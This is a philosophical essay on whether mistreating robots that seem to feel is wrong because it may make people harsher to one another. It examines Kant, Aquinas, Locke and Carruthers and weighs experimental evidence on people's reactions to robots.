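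The first two claims are moral ones, and no research on robots could establish them. Suppose psychologists proved that beating robot dogs makes parents rougher with their children. This finding would give parents a reason to stop only if it matters morally what happens to children. Doing without Kant is therefore different from doing without any moral theory. A defender who says only that she doesn't want people to get hurt has already taken a moral position, even though nearly everyone shares it.

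Because of that wide agreement, Flattery can reasonably assume his second premise without argument. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much welfare they produce, can accept it because harm to people is bad, and a religious believer can accept it because God forbids cruelty to people. But the two may disagree about how much added risk is too much, and about whether a benefit to one person can make up for a danger to another. In harder cases, then, a defender of the argument has to say which theory she is relying on.

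### Aquinas, Locke and Carruthers

About five centuries before Kant, the theologian Thomas Aquinas linked cruelty to animals with cruelty to people in his *Summa contra Gentiles*, which Joseph Rickaby translated in abridged form as *Of God and His Creatures*. Aquinas starts from God's government of the world. Beings with intellect control their own acts, so God provides for them for their own sake and provides other creatures for their use. Aquinas compares the world to an army, which has soldiers for their own sake, because they win the victory, and grooms and armourers for the sake of the soldiers. In his view, the purpose of the universe is God, and only beings with intellect can reach him, by knowing and loving him.

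For Aquinas, then, killing animals is no sin. He has to explain why the Bible forbids some cruelty to them, such as killing a mother bird along with her young. He suggests that one purpose is to stop people who are cruel to animals from going on "to do the like to men." Another is to prevent financial loss to the person who does the harm or to someone else. He also allows that a prohibition may have a hidden meaning. On the first explanation, the ban exists to protect people, and Aquinas doesn't need a duty to oneself to support it. He also doesn't share Kant's view that people can have duties only to someone they can meet in experience, since he holds that the ban comes from God.

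Aquinas classes animals as instruments, and a robot literally is one. His first explanation would cover robots if beating them led to beating people. His second would count against a man who wrecks his own robot dog, but only in the same way as if he had wrecked his own car.

John Locke made a similar claim in *Some Thoughts Concerning Education*, a 1690s book of advice for parents. He had noticed that children often torment young birds and butterflies, apparently with pleasure. He warned that the habit of tormenting and killing animals will gradually "harden their minds even towards men", and cited the practice of keeping butchers off juries in capital cases. He also praised a mother who let her daughters keep dogs, squirrels and birds but often took the animals away if the girls neglected them.

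Locke bases his argument in this passage on everyone's duty to preserve all mankind as far as he can, which he calls the true principle for regulating religion, politics and morality. The passage contains no theory of binding wills and does not say that animals lack moral status. Locke wants children to be tender to "all sensible creatures", meaning those that can feel, but he doesn't say whether they owe this tenderness to the creatures or to the people they might otherwise harm. A reader who believes in direct duties to animals can accept everything he says here about habit.

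Locke's test for judging a child's wrongdoing also applies to robots. He says parents should consider only "what root it springs from, and what habit it is like to establish", and should overlook damage that comes from play or ignorance. So a boy who breaks a robot dog by playing too roughly has done nothing that needs correcting, while a boy who enjoys making it whimper may have, even if it doesn't break. But Locke distinguishes the pleasure of spoiling things for no purpose from the worse pleasure of hurting something that can feel pain. Someone who knows that a robot feels nothing can get only the first pleasure from mistreating it, unless he enjoys imagining that it can feel pain.

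Peter Carruthers, in the essay *The Animals Issue*, is the closest of the three to the present debate. As a contractualist, he thinks moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on under suitable conditions. In John Rawls's version of the theory, the agents choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. In T. M. Scanlon's, they know who they are and look for rules that nobody with the same aim could reasonably reject. Carruthers argues that both versions give moral status to rational agents, meaning beings that can follow universal rules and think about what would happen if most people adopted them.

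Babies and senile people cannot do this. Carruthers gives them moral status for the sake of social stability, because people love their children and elderly relatives so deeply that they would violently resist rules that left those relatives unprotected. He does not extend this argument to pets. People are less attached to pets, he says, and keeping them may be only a local custom, so the agents might decide to discourage attachments that interfere with good moral decisions. He could say the same about attachment to robots.

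Carruthers assumes that most animals can suffer but denies that people owe them anything directly. To explain why cruelty to them is still wrong, he imagines Astrid, who leaves the solar system forever in a rocket and, out of boredom, uses her cat as a dartboard. Nobody will find out, and she will never meet another human being. He says her act is wrong because it shows that she is cruel, and cruelty is a bad trait because cruel people are likely to hurt other people.

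This does not obviously apply to Astrid, who has no other people left to hurt. *Contractualism and Character* (1992), a chapter of Carruthers's earlier book on animals, gives his answer. Contracting agents consider results when they decide which traits everyone should try to develop. People can then criticise anyone who lacks those traits, even where the lack makes no difference. Astrid is open to this criticism because she has failed to do her fair share. This account replaces Kant's idea that moral requirements bind whatever the results, because results justify the general requirement but do not decide each case.

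In the same chapter, Astrid's grandfather travels with her. He has often said he does not care what happens to his body, and when he dies, she idly cuts it up and feeds it to the cat. Carruthers thinks this is wrong too, though a utilitarian would have to disagree because no harm results. He suggests that a corpse is an image of the person who has died, and perhaps of people in general, so attacking it shows an attitude towards people. Since a corpse feels nothing, it is a closer precedent for robots than the cat is. A humanoid robot is also an image of a person. But a robot dog is an image of a dog, so beating it would show something about the man's attitude to people only if that attitude is connected to his attitude to dogs. Carruthers also relies on the fact that every culture has ceremonies for its dead, but no such universal custom exists for machines.

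Carruthers accepts that the duty he defends regarding animals depends on local culture. In Western countries people treat pets as members of the family, and children often first hear about cruelty when someone tells them not to pull out the cat's whiskers. Someone brought up this way who tortures a dog is probably cruel to people too. In a culture without pets, a cook who slowly strangles a dog because this is supposed to improve the meat may not be a cruel person. By the same reasoning, beating a robot dog would reveal more about its owner's character in a society where families treat such robots as pets than in one that uses them only as laboratory equipment.

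Motive matters as well. In *Contractualism and Character*, Carruthers argues that almost any serious motive is enough to keep an act from showing a cruel disposition. He thinks technicians who test detergents on animals for a living are not necessarily less kind to people, and that the most brutal butcher can be a loving parent. This contradicts Locke's view of butchers, and moral theory cannot settle which of them is right. If Carruthers is right, the engineers who kicked Spot to test its balance showed nothing bad about their character, but a man who beats his robot dog for pleasure might.

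Aquinas, Locke and Carruthers show that the argument does not need Kant's theory of obligation, but they are weaker evidence that it can do without his exclusion of animals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* classes Aquinas and Carruthers with Kant among those who deny animals moral status or equal consideration and object to harming them only because of what it does to human morality. Both, like Kant, give a special place to beings that can reason. Carruthers also shows some Kantian influence, since he draws on Rawls, whom Camenzind discusses among the Kantians who have trouble with the moral status of animals. Only Locke's passage leaves room for direct duties to animals, and he doesn't say whether there are any.

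### If sentience gives moral status

Someone who thinks that animals count morally because they can feel has a direct reason not to be cruel to dogs, so the indirect argument gives her a second, less important reason. For robots that feel nothing, only the indirect reason applies.

Flattery goes too far in saying that it makes little sense to advance the argument without assuming that sentience gives moral status. A strict Kantian or a follower of Carruthers can advance it too, since each can say that robots lack whatever gives moral status and that people have it. Sentience is one candidate for what gives moral status, but the argument doesn't depend on choosing it.

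Basing moral status on sentience does have an advantage, however, because it easily covers babies, who feel pain but cannot yet set ends or follow principles. Babies are among the people most at risk from a callous adult, and Carruthers needed a separate argument about social stability to include them.

Sentience also affects how a robot dog compares with a real one. As Sebo points out, on Kant's view ripping the head off a kitten is no worse in itself than ripping the head off a teddy bear. Any difference must come from the people who care about them or from the habits such acts produce. If a man is determined to beat either his dog or his robot dog, a defender of the risk reading must therefore ask which beating would make him more dangerous to people. Someone who thinks the dog's pain counts has an obvious reason to prefer that he beat the robot. She may even want robots to replace animals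 in some painful experiments, and would not want a rule strict enough to prevent this.

### The objection that robots do not suffer

David Levy, who writes about artificial intelligence, argued in 2009 that animals are a poor model for robot rights. In the passage Flattery quotes, he calls it "an extremely important difference" that animals can suffer and robots cannot. In *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) accept that robots and animals have some features in common, but they also think the comparison is misleading because robots do not suffer. According to a summary from the University of Bergen, the shared features include being trainable, being able to help or harm people, and being able to make people feel attached to them. The usual comparison, according to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), is with pets and domesticated animals,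 such as a sheepdog that is also part of the family.

The objection succeeds against anyone who claims that robots deserve protection for their own sake, but defenders of the indirect argument do not claim this about robots that feel nothing. Flattery replies that even the argument about animals was never based directly on preventing suffering. A man who keeps kicking stray dogs despite their cries may wear down his reluctance to cause pain and become more likely to hurt people. The reason against the kicking is this effect on his habits, and Flattery thinks that beating a robot with similar reactions could have the same effect. So for the indirect argument, he says, the fact that only the animal suffers is not a relevant moral difference.

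Kant could easily give this reply, because he thought that an animal's suffering could not place anyone under a duty. Someone who thinks suffering is the main reason to spare animals can also give it, provided she uses it only to show that the robot argument is consistent. Suppose a father stops his son from throwing stones at a neighbour's windows, partly because of the cost and partly because the boy may start throwing stones at people. Only the second reason applies at a derelict house whose windows are worth nothing. Similarly, she can object to kicking a dog both for the dog's sake and for the sake of people, and apply only the second objection to robots.

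She cannot, however, use the case of animals as evidence in the way a Kantian can. Suppose a strict Kantian is certain that it is wrong to set fire to a cat, even in private. On his theory, the cat's pain cannot explain this, so he has some reason to believe that cruelty damages people, because otherwise the act would not be wrong. Carruthers reasons similarly about teenagers who are about to burn a cat. He says that failing to account for the wrong would count seriously against contractualism, and then explains it through the teenagers' character. But someone who bases moral status on sentience can already explain the wrong by the cat's pain. However certain she is that the teenagers do wrong, this gives her no reason to think that cruelty to animals spreads to people.

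So for her, the argument does not "logically extend" from animals to robots, in Darling's phrase. She is sure about the cat because it feels pain. A robot feels none, so she needs independent evidence that mistreating robots affects people. Flattery's reply does not supply that evidence or answer Johnson and Verdicchio's further claim that comparisons with animals also mislead us about how mistreating robots affects the way people treat each other. That effect depends partly on whether people who know that a robot feels nothing still react to it as they would to an animal.

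She also has less reason to think the duty is strong. A strict Kantian needs the indirect reason to support the entire ban on cruelty to animals, so he may expect it to support a serious ban on cruelty to robots. She has always relied mainly on the animal's pain, and may never have considered how much the indirect reason would justify alone. Carruthers did consider it, and in *Contractualism and Character* he found that it justifies rather little. It rules out hurting animals for fun or for trivial reasons, but he sees nothing wrong with the character of farm-hands whose work makes animals suffer, provided they limit the pain where they easily can.

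Anyone who wants to copy laws against animal abuse for robots faces the same difficulty. Flattery grants that these laws usually rest on the view that animals are sentient, but points out that a community of strict Kantians could have passed them too. But legislators who think suffering is what matters will have set their penalties with the animals' pain in mind. Before applying the same penalties to a man who beats his own robot dog, they would have to work out how much of the punishment could be justified by the danger to people alone.

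## Does cruelty to robots carry over to people?

A law against beating one's own robot would have to rest on the danger to people, and the size of that danger is a question for psychology. Flattery puts the psychology into a single premise, but cruelty to robots hardens people in the way Kant described only if all of these claims are true:

1. Robots that behave as if they could be hurt set off moral reactions in people, such as pity or reluctance to hit them.
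2. People who keep overriding these reactions come to have them more weakly.
3. People whose reactions have weakened in this way treat other people worse.

Ignoring pity for a robot leaves someone worse off only if it weakens such reactions and people behave worse without them. The robot experiments that Flattery cites all concern whether people have these reactions. For the other two claims, he relies on research about violent video games and cruelty to animals.

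### Do people react to robots as if they could be hurt?

In *To kill a mockingbird robot* (2007), Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues gave each of 25 students a torch and a Microbug, a cheap crawling robot that steers towards light. Some robots followed the torch well, while others had one light sensor turned down and wandered. After three minutes, a computer announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, regardless of how it had behaved. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and told the student to kill the robot. Students hit the torch-following robots 3.4 times on average and the wandering ones 9.6 times.

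Flattery cites this as evidence that people resist striking robots that seem intelligent. But the number of blows is a poor measure of resistance, since one hard blow can do more damage than five timid ones. Bartneck and colleagues note that a student who thought the robot was alive might have killed it with a single strong blow to spare it suffering. They had planned to time how long each student hesitated but could not because the camera recorded no sound. They call their result an indication rather than solid proof. The students' comments are more informative than the count. One wrote that the robot was innocent, and another that the task was inhumane. Almost all the students giggled or laughed during the task, and all 25 robots still ended up damaged.

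The same laboratory did time hesitation in another experiment. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a small robot with a movable face. The iCat gave either good or bad advice, and it was either polite or pushy. Participants then had to switch it off with a dial while it begged them not to. They had read that this would erase its memory and personality forever. On average, they took 34.5 seconds when the robot had been polite and given good advice, and 11.8 seconds when it had been pushy and given bad advice.

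All the participants switched the robot off, however. The analysis covered only 38 of the 49 people recruited, mostly because a software error spoiled the game for the first seven. Eight people met the clever and polite robot, and the time they took to switch it off varied so widely that one or two slow participants could have raised the average considerably. People may also let a talking machine finish its sentence without pitying it.

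According to Slashdot's *New Study Finds It's Harder To Turn Off a Robot*, 43 volunteers heard a robot called Nao say that it was afraid of the dark and beg them not to switch it off. Thirteen refused to switch it off, and the other 30 took about twice as long on average to do so as volunteers whose robot did not protest.

Someone might hesitate to smash a robot only because it looks expensive. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, tried to separate this motive from sympathy. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect, and then hit it with a mallet. The toy moved for some participants and lay still for others. Some also read a story about it first. In one version, the toy was called Frank, was friendly but easily distracted, and liked the colour red best. In another, it had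 no name but had once got out of the building and behaved oddly ever since.

People who had read nothing waited 3.5 seconds before striking, compared with 5.4 seconds for those who had read about Frank and 6.1 seconds for those who had read the other story. These differences only just reached statistical significance, on a test for an effect in one direction. Movement made no significant difference (4.8 seconds when the toy moved and 5.1 when it didn't). The stories had their clearest effect when the toy lay still, raising the average wait from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds.

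Darling and colleagues also gave participants a standard empathy questionnaire. Those who scored above the median for compassion towards others hesitated for 6.4 seconds, and those below it for 3.6. This suggests that sympathy caused at least part of the hesitation, since compassionate people have no special reason to worry about the price of a toy. However, participants answered the questionnaire after the mallet task, and people who have just found it hard to hit a toy bug may describe themselves as more compassionate than they otherwise would.

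Several researchers have used videos instead. In *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*, Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2008) found that people who watched humans mistreat robots felt more for human-looking robots than for mechanical-looking ones. Viewers said how sorry they felt for each robot and which one they would save in an earthquake. A related web experiment with 120 people gave the same result, but people's general ability to empathise did not predict how much they felt for the robots, which fits badly with the mallet study. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, forty volunteers became physically agitated when they watched someone abuse a robot that cried and choked, and reported negative feelings afterwards.

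Darling's best-known evidence comes from workshops in which she gave groups of people Pleos, robotic baby dinosaurs, to play with for about 45 minutes. After a break she told each group to punish its Pleo, and everyone resisted to some degree. When she then told them to destroy it, everyone refused. As Flattery acknowledges, these were not controlled experiments. There were no comparison groups that skipped the play or received some other appealing object. Each person also decided in front of the others, which might well have held back someone who would have smashed the Pleo when alone.

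Together, the studies make it likely that many people feel something when a robot appears to suffer. They provide much less evidence that the feeling is strong, since most participants who had to act against it did so within seconds.

### Knowing that the robot feels nothing

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why killing animals should make anyone more likely to harm people, if nothing a person does to an animal is wrong in itself. Someone who keeps a clear distinction between animals and people in mind would have no obvious reason to start harming people. Similarly, a batter who enjoys hitting a baseball squarely does not become more likely to hit people's heads, because he understands that heads are different. Nozick granted that only evidence can show whether cruelty spreads, but he thought that if it does, this needs explaining.

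Cruelty to animals could carry over to people because a man who keeps kicking dogs loses his reluctance to cause pain, and children feel pain too. But a robot dog feels no pain, so beating one doesn't get him used to causing it. The difference between a robot dog and a child is about as clear as the difference between a baseball and a head, and a man who beats his robot dog in private knows exactly what that difference is.

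Paula Sweeney made this point against the robot argument in 2022. In a passage that Flattery quotes, she says we believe that an animal's pain behaviour comes from pain, but explicitly believe that a robot's does not. So a man who regularly smashes robots may only be getting used to smashing things he believes feel nothing, which would give his neighbours no more reason to worry than if he regularly broke up old furniture.

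Flattery replies that our moral reactions respond mainly to the behaviour we observe and much less to our considered beliefs. Almost nobody who winced at the video of Spot thought that the robot could suffer, and Darling's workshop participants did not want to "hurt" dinosaurs they knew were machines. He adds that people rely on these reactions with each other because they have no time to deliberate about every encounter. If beating robots weakens a reaction that does not depend on belief, then knowing that robots cannot suffer will not prevent this.

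The experiments support part of this reply. Bartneck's and Darling's teams did not ask participants whether they thought the robot could feel, but it is safe to assume that few adults think a toy bug feels pain, and many participants still hesitated. Knowing that a robot feels nothing evidently does not prevent this hesitation.

Flattery also needs behaviour to matter *more* than belief, but the evidence for this is weaker. Darling's mallet study comes closest to testing it, because it varied the toy's behaviour separately from what people read about it. The toy's movement had no clear effect, but the stories did. BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* partly attributes reactions to robots to a hardwired response to physical motion, which the mallet study does not support. Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants may have disliked insects, or that the toy's simple scuttling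 did not live up to the stories, so a better robot might give a different result. Even so, the finding is awkward for Flattery to cite, because the stories included details that no one could observe in the toy's behaviour, such as Frank's favourite colour.

The stories also gave no one a reason to believe that the toy could feel. They seem to have engaged the imagination, as a novel does. Sweeney's account of social robots, fictional dualism, treats a robot's personality as a fiction attached to a real machine. If she is right, pity for a robot resembles pity for a character in a novel. Darling and colleagues have some evidence against this. Hesitation was associated with compassion for others, but not significantly with the tendency to identify with fictional characters. An earlier study, in which people watched videos of a robot being tortured, did find a link with that tendency. People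 may therefore treat robots on screens more like fiction than they treat robots in front of them, though 101 participants are too few to settle this.

Belief also seems to affect how strongly people react. In one experiment, 265 people responded to a human or one of two robots being treated affectionately or mistreated. Their feelings towards the robots followed the same pattern as their feelings towards the human but were less intense. Bartneck repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a Lego robot as the victim. All twenty participants gave it the highest electric shock, although they worried about it and sympathised with it. In Milgram's original study, where participants thought they were shocking a person, 65 per cent gave the highest shock. The two studies differ in many ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Bartneck's participants knew they were shocking a robot.

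It is also unclear whether behaviour resembling pain causes these reactions. When 140 people watched a man talking to an Amazon Echo, a speaker with a voice but no face or limbs, those who saw him being rude felt more empathy with the device than those who saw him being neutral. They may have been responding to the man's conduct rather than to anything the speaker did. Küster and colleagues suggest that unexpectedly human-like abilities make a robot seem to have a mind, while its appearance may attract compassion. *Improving Evaluations of Robots* (2022), however, starts from the hypothesis that people feel more for a robot in trouble when they think it has more of a mind. If so, a man who is certain that his robot has no mind should feel less for it than most people would.

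Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, raised a related doubt in a paper that Flattery discusses. He suggested that assaulting a robot can encourage assaults on people only if the robot represents a person. Flattery replies that either people react to robots without representing them as sentient, in which case Sparrow's principle is false, or they represent them that way automatically, in which case the danger remains. The first half of this reply fails because Sparrow's principle concerns when conduct spreads from robots to people. Someone may wince at a robot without thinking of a living being, but that does not show that his conduct will spread. Sweeney's objection survives for the same reason. Flattery has good evidence that people can react to robots in spite of what they believe, but he also needs evidence that people who lose this reaction to robots will, despite their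 beliefs, lose it toward people too.

### Do the reactions wear down, and does conduct follow?

Someone who beats a yelping robot every evening may become less responsive to yelps and cries in general, or may learn only that this machine's yelps mean nothing. Similarly, a man whose smoke alarm goes off whenever he makes toast could become slower to get out of bed when a hotel alarm sounds, or he could learn only that his kitchen alarm is unreliable and still leave the hotel as quickly as anyone else. The indirect-duty argument for robot rights depends on the broader effect. If the person beating the robot learns only the narrower lesson, practice may even sharpen the distinction that Nozick wanted people to keep in mind.

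The hammer, dial and mallet studies cannot distinguish these possibilities because each measured a single encounter lasting a few minutes. To show that a reaction weakens over time, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly and find that they hesitated less each time and also reacted less to human distress. A drop in hesitation alone could just mean that the novelty had worn off, as it does when someone watches a horror film for the fifth time.

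Even a real loss of sympathy need not change how someone behaves. Kant described a philanthropist who has lost his sympathy for others through his own sorrows but still helps them out of duty. Less admirable people refrain from violence out of habit or fear of the police. Flattery is probably right that most of us depend on immediate feeling in ordinary dealings, as when a colleague's hurt expression stops a joke before any principle does. It is still unclear how much worse people would behave with somewhat less of that feeling.

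Some recent experiments measure how people treat each other after contact with machines. Dolan (2025), writing for PsyPost in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, describes five main experiments from the *Journal of Consumer Psychology*. Researchers presented participants with robots or chatbots that showed either high or low social and emotional ability, asked how human the machines and real people seemed, and measured behaviour towards people. The first experiment, conducted online with 195 people, measured their willingness to mistreat human employees. The "dehumanization" in the title refers to the idea that people seem less human as machines come to seem more so.

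Unlike the hammer and dial studies, this research examines conduct towards people, but it did not require participants to be cruel to a machine. The researchers varied how emotional the machine seemed, not how anyone treated it. If the effect is real, emotionally convincing robots could make people treat each other worse even if everyone was kind to the robots. That would be a reason to build fewer of them, but it would not support the claim that cruelty to robots causes the harm.

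Mistreating machines might instead make people less cruel to one another. BBC Science Focus raises the possibility that people could usefully take out their aggression on robots that writhe and scream. Fierce Network's *Holy @%$#! People swear less severely at 'digital humans,' research shows* reports a study that is at most weak evidence for this. Alan Dennis, a professor at the Kelley School, and his colleagues deliberately annoyed people who were using automated customer service. Those who then swore at a chatbot were likely to leave negative feedback, but those who swore at a realistic video avatar were less likely to, which suggested that telling off something with a human face is cathartic. However, the study measured how customers rated a company, which is very different from how they treat a spouse. People may also have liked the avatar better.

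Neither of these newer lines of research provides the causal evidence Flattery found missing, because neither tests whether people who have been cruel to a machine go on to treat others differently than people who have not.

Roboticists are not well placed to dismiss carry-over, though. *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (Sparrow, 2020) points out that anyone who wants robots to teach children, or to give violent people a harmless outlet, already assumes that what people do with robots changes how they behave elsewhere. Sparrow also mentions advertising, which companies pay for because it works, even though viewers know that the happy family at the breakfast table are actors. So knowing that something is fiction does not always stop it from influencing people. But advertisers want viewers to do something harmless that they may already be inclined to do. Someone about to hit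 a child usually has strong reasons not to, and a slight change in feeling may not be enough to overcome them.

### Violent video games and cruelty to animals

Without direct evidence about robots, both sides draw comparisons with violent video games. Sweeney asks why worries about violence to robots should turn out to be better supported than worries about these games. Flattery answers that the research on games is less reassuring than she supposes. He quotes a 2020 resolution in which the American Psychological Association (APA) associates violent games with more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and with less empathy and helpfulness. In the same resolution, the APA distinguishes aggression, such as yelling and pushing, from violence, and warns against blaming violence on games.

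Sparrow says opinion on media violence is split between two camps that scorn each other. One, which includes many social psychologists, finds it obvious that violent entertainment makes people more violent. The other, which includes many scholars of games and culture, sees little or no evidence of this and stresses that nobody has shown an effect on national rates of violent crime.

Researchers who disagree about whether violent video games make players more aggressive report similar figures. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) pooled 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. After controlling for players' initial aggression and other background factors, they found that violent games predicted slightly more physical aggression later, with a standardised effect of about 0.08 (0 means no relation). Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), who are sceptics, pooled 28 samples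 with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of about 0.06. On either figure, gaming accounts for less than one per cent of the differences in aggression between players. Prescott's team concludes that violent games make players more aggressive, while Drummond's team concludes that the effect is too small to matter in practice.

If beating robots had an effect of similar size, Flattery's empirical premise would be true, because it requires only that people become *more likely* to treat others badly. Whether such a small increase would justify protecting robots is a moral question.

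Flattery gives two reasons why studies of games may understate the danger from robots. First, ethics committees would not let researchers give players the means and opportunity to assault real people, so it is unsurprising that experiments have not found a link with serious violence. Second, a robot has a body, which probably affects people more than a figure on a screen does. The first reason explains why evidence is missing but does not make the effect more likely to exist. The second is plausible, but nobody knows how much a robot's body affects the way people later treat each other, as opposed to their immediate reaction to the robot.

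He prefers the comparison with cruelty to animals, because researchers have found considerable evidence that people who abuse animals are more likely to be violent towards people. Arnold Arluke and colleagues (1999), for example, compared 153 people prosecuted for animal abuse in Massachusetts with 153 of their neighbours. The abusers were about five times as likely to have a record of violent crime. This is a much stronger relationship than any in the research on games.

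Sweeney objects that an association does not show which way the influence runs, and the Massachusetts records support her. The animal abuse was no more likely to come before the violent crimes than after them. The abusers also had more convictions for theft and drug offences, which cruelty to animals is unlikely to cause. A general disregard for rules and for other creatures' interests would explain all of this. A violent man may also hurt the family dog to frighten his wife, in which case his violence towards her explains his cruelty to the dog.

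Flattery concedes that a shared cause, such as a lack of empathy, probably explains some cases. But he doubts that it explains all of them, and he thinks people who already lack empathy may get worse if they keep abusing animals. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the association alone cannot establish either. If the abuse is only a symptom, preventing it does not make anyone safer.

Even if cruelty to animals were proven to cause cruelty to people, it would not follow that cruelty to robots does too. A robot dog resembles an animal in having a body that flinches and cries out, but it resembles a video game character in what people believe about it, since players know that the figures on the screen feel nothing. If Flattery is right that carry-over depends on observed behaviour, the research on animals is the better guide. If Sweeney is right that it depends on belief, the research on games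 is the better guide, and any effect is likely to be tiny. The choice of comparison therefore depends on the dispute it is supposed to help settle. Flattery admits that he ranks the evidence from his own point of view, so someone who has not yet sided with him has no reason to prefer the more alarming comparison with animals.

### How researchers could test the whole chain

A direct test would have to follow the same people from their first reaction to a robot to their treatment of other people. Researchers could bring adults with no history of violence into a laboratory for ten short sessions over several weeks. One randomly chosen group would hit a lifelike robot dog that yelps and cowers. Another would hit the same robot with its sounds and movements switched off, and a third would steer the robot around obstacles.

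At the first session, the researchers would record how long participants hesitated and how much they sweated when the robot yelped. By the tenth, they could see whether these reactions had faded and whether the same participants had also become less responsive to films of humans in pain. They could measure conduct safely by using small unkindnesses. For example, participants might choose how loud a blast of noise to give an opponent in a game. The opponent would really be a computer program, and the researchers would explain this afterwards. Housemates who did not know which group a participant was in could also rate that person's patience every week.

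The group that hits the silent robot controls for the possibility that practice at hitting might make people rougher, whatever they hit. If both hitting groups became rougher by the same amount, hitting a punchbag would presumably be as bad as hitting a robot dog, and the result would give no special reason to protect robots that seem to feel. If the robot argument is right, people who hit the yelping robot will change more, and the participants whose reactions to human pain fade most will treat people worse.

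The same trial could test Flattery's reply to Sweeney. Before each session, half the people with yelping robots would look inside the robot and see the sensor that detects a blow and the sound file it triggers. This reminder should make little difference if carry-over depends on observed behaviour, but should remove most of the effect if it depends on belief.

Such a trial is ethically risky because, if the carry-over claim is true, it will make some participants treat people worse. The researchers would have to tell volunteers this in advance, keep the sessions mild, and stop if the housemates' ratings began to fall. It would be safer to start with people who already treat lifelike robots roughly, at work or for fun, and pay a random half of them to stop for a few months, because the researchers would not be encouraging anyone to be cruel. If cruelty to robots makes people harsher towards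 each other, those who stop should become gentler than those who continue.

Either version would need far more people than the existing robot studies had. If beating robots affects conduct about as much as sceptics estimate that violent games do, researchers would need roughly 1,100 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance. With 38 people in two equal groups, as many as in the iCat analysis, they could reliably detect only an effect more than seven times as large. A trial also measures averages, so it could show that beating yelping robots makes people in general a little rougher, but not that it made any particular person rougher.

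## Resting the argument on harm to people

An average effect may be all that a defender needs to show if she gives up Kant's theory and appeals simply to danger. On this version, people should not beat robots that seem to feel, because doing so puts other people at risk. With this reason filled in behind the second premise, Flattery's argument becomes:

1. People who regularly treat sentient-like robots badly become likelier to harm other people.
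2. It is wrong to make oneself likelier to harm other people without a good enough reason.
3. So it is wrong to treat sentient-like robots badly on a regular basis without a good enough reason.

The conclusion now covers only regular mistreatment, and the phrase about a good enough reason leaves room for exceptions.

People with very different moral theories can accept step 2. A consequentialist judges conduct by its results, so a higher chance of assault counts against whatever raises it. A rights theorist thinks each person has claims, such as a claim not to be hit, that benefits to others cannot cancel. She can add that these claims require some precautions. For example, a man who knows he throws punches when drunk owes it to his friends to stop at two beers. A contractualist asks which rules nobody could reasonably reject, and compares what each person stands to lose. A rule against mistreating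 robots would make the owner give up a pastime, but without the rule his neighbour risks a broken jaw.

The rights theorist might hesitate because the man can always decide not to hit anyone. Perhaps he may do what he likes with his robot as long as he keeps his temper with people. That would be reasonable if his self-control were secure, but according to step 1, beating the robot weakens it.

### An example with invented numbers

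Suppose 50,000 people regularly abuse robots, and each would have a 1.0 per cent chance of assaulting someone in a given year without this habit. (All the figures here are invented.) If each assailant commits one assault, we should expect 500 assaults a year from this group. If abusing robots raises each person's chance to 1.1 per cent, we should expect 550. But if it gives people an outlet and lowers the chance to 0.9 per cent, we should expect 450, and a defender who cares only about harm to people then has a reason to let the abuse continue.

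So the facts now determine whether there is a duty at all, how strong it is, and even whether it is a duty to treat robots well or badly. The possibility of a duty to treat them badly recalls Wood's objection about torturing puppies, but it is much less of a problem here because a robot, unlike a puppy, would not suffer. Someone who thinks only about harm can readily accept it.

Even on the gloomy assumption, the duty is fairly weak for any one person. Each abuser adds a thousandth of an assault a year, so a thousand people would have to give up the habit for a year to prevent one assault. In a country of 50 million, the fifty extra assaults a year raise the average person's yearly risk of being assaulted by one in a million. Still, beating robots is not much to give up, and those assaults matter to the people who are hurt.

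Consequentialists, rights theorists and contractualists may also disagree when the abuse affects some abusers differently from others. Suppose that 40,000 of the abusers find it calming and their chance of assaulting someone falls from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, while the other 10,000 become more violent and theirs rises from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The calmer group commits 80 fewer assaults and the rougher group commits 50 more, so there are 30 fewer overall. A consequentialist will want the abuse to continue unless she can find a way to stop only the rougher group. A rights theorist may answer that the 50 new victims have a complaint, and that other people's safety does not make up for their injuries. A contractualist has to decide whether to compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will get hurt, when nearly everybody gains slightly, or their losses afterwards, when some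 have been injured and gained nothing.

### How much chance is enough?

Researchers might never detect an effect of this size. They would need about 163,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent at the usual significance level, but the imaginary country has only 50,000 robot abusers. Anyone who rests the argument on harm must therefore say what people should do while nobody knows whether the effect exists.

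Anderson gives the most cautious answer, that "any chance" of bad effects on people is enough. She was asking which rules to program into intelligent machines. She points out that in Asimov's story, the bullies who order the robot Andrew to take himself apart also insult the man who comes to his rescue, calling him "pudgy". She takes this as an example of mistreating a robot leading to mistreating a person. But the men could equally well be bullies who would have insulted him anyway.

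In the 2008 version of the paper, Anderson adds that she does not necessarily agree with Kant that robots like Andrew lack moral standing. She claims only that if they lack it, indirect duties to human beings are still a good reason to treat them respectfully. So she can do without Kant's theory of who has moral standing, but she still has to justify setting the standard of proof so low.

Taken literally, her standard means that a one-in-a-billion chance of harm counts as much as a 50% chance. It also leaves out the possibility that abusing robots might be an outlet for violence, in which case a rule requiring people to respect robots would lead to more assaults. If any chance of harm to people were enough to forbid something, both abusing robots and requiring people to respect them would be forbidden.

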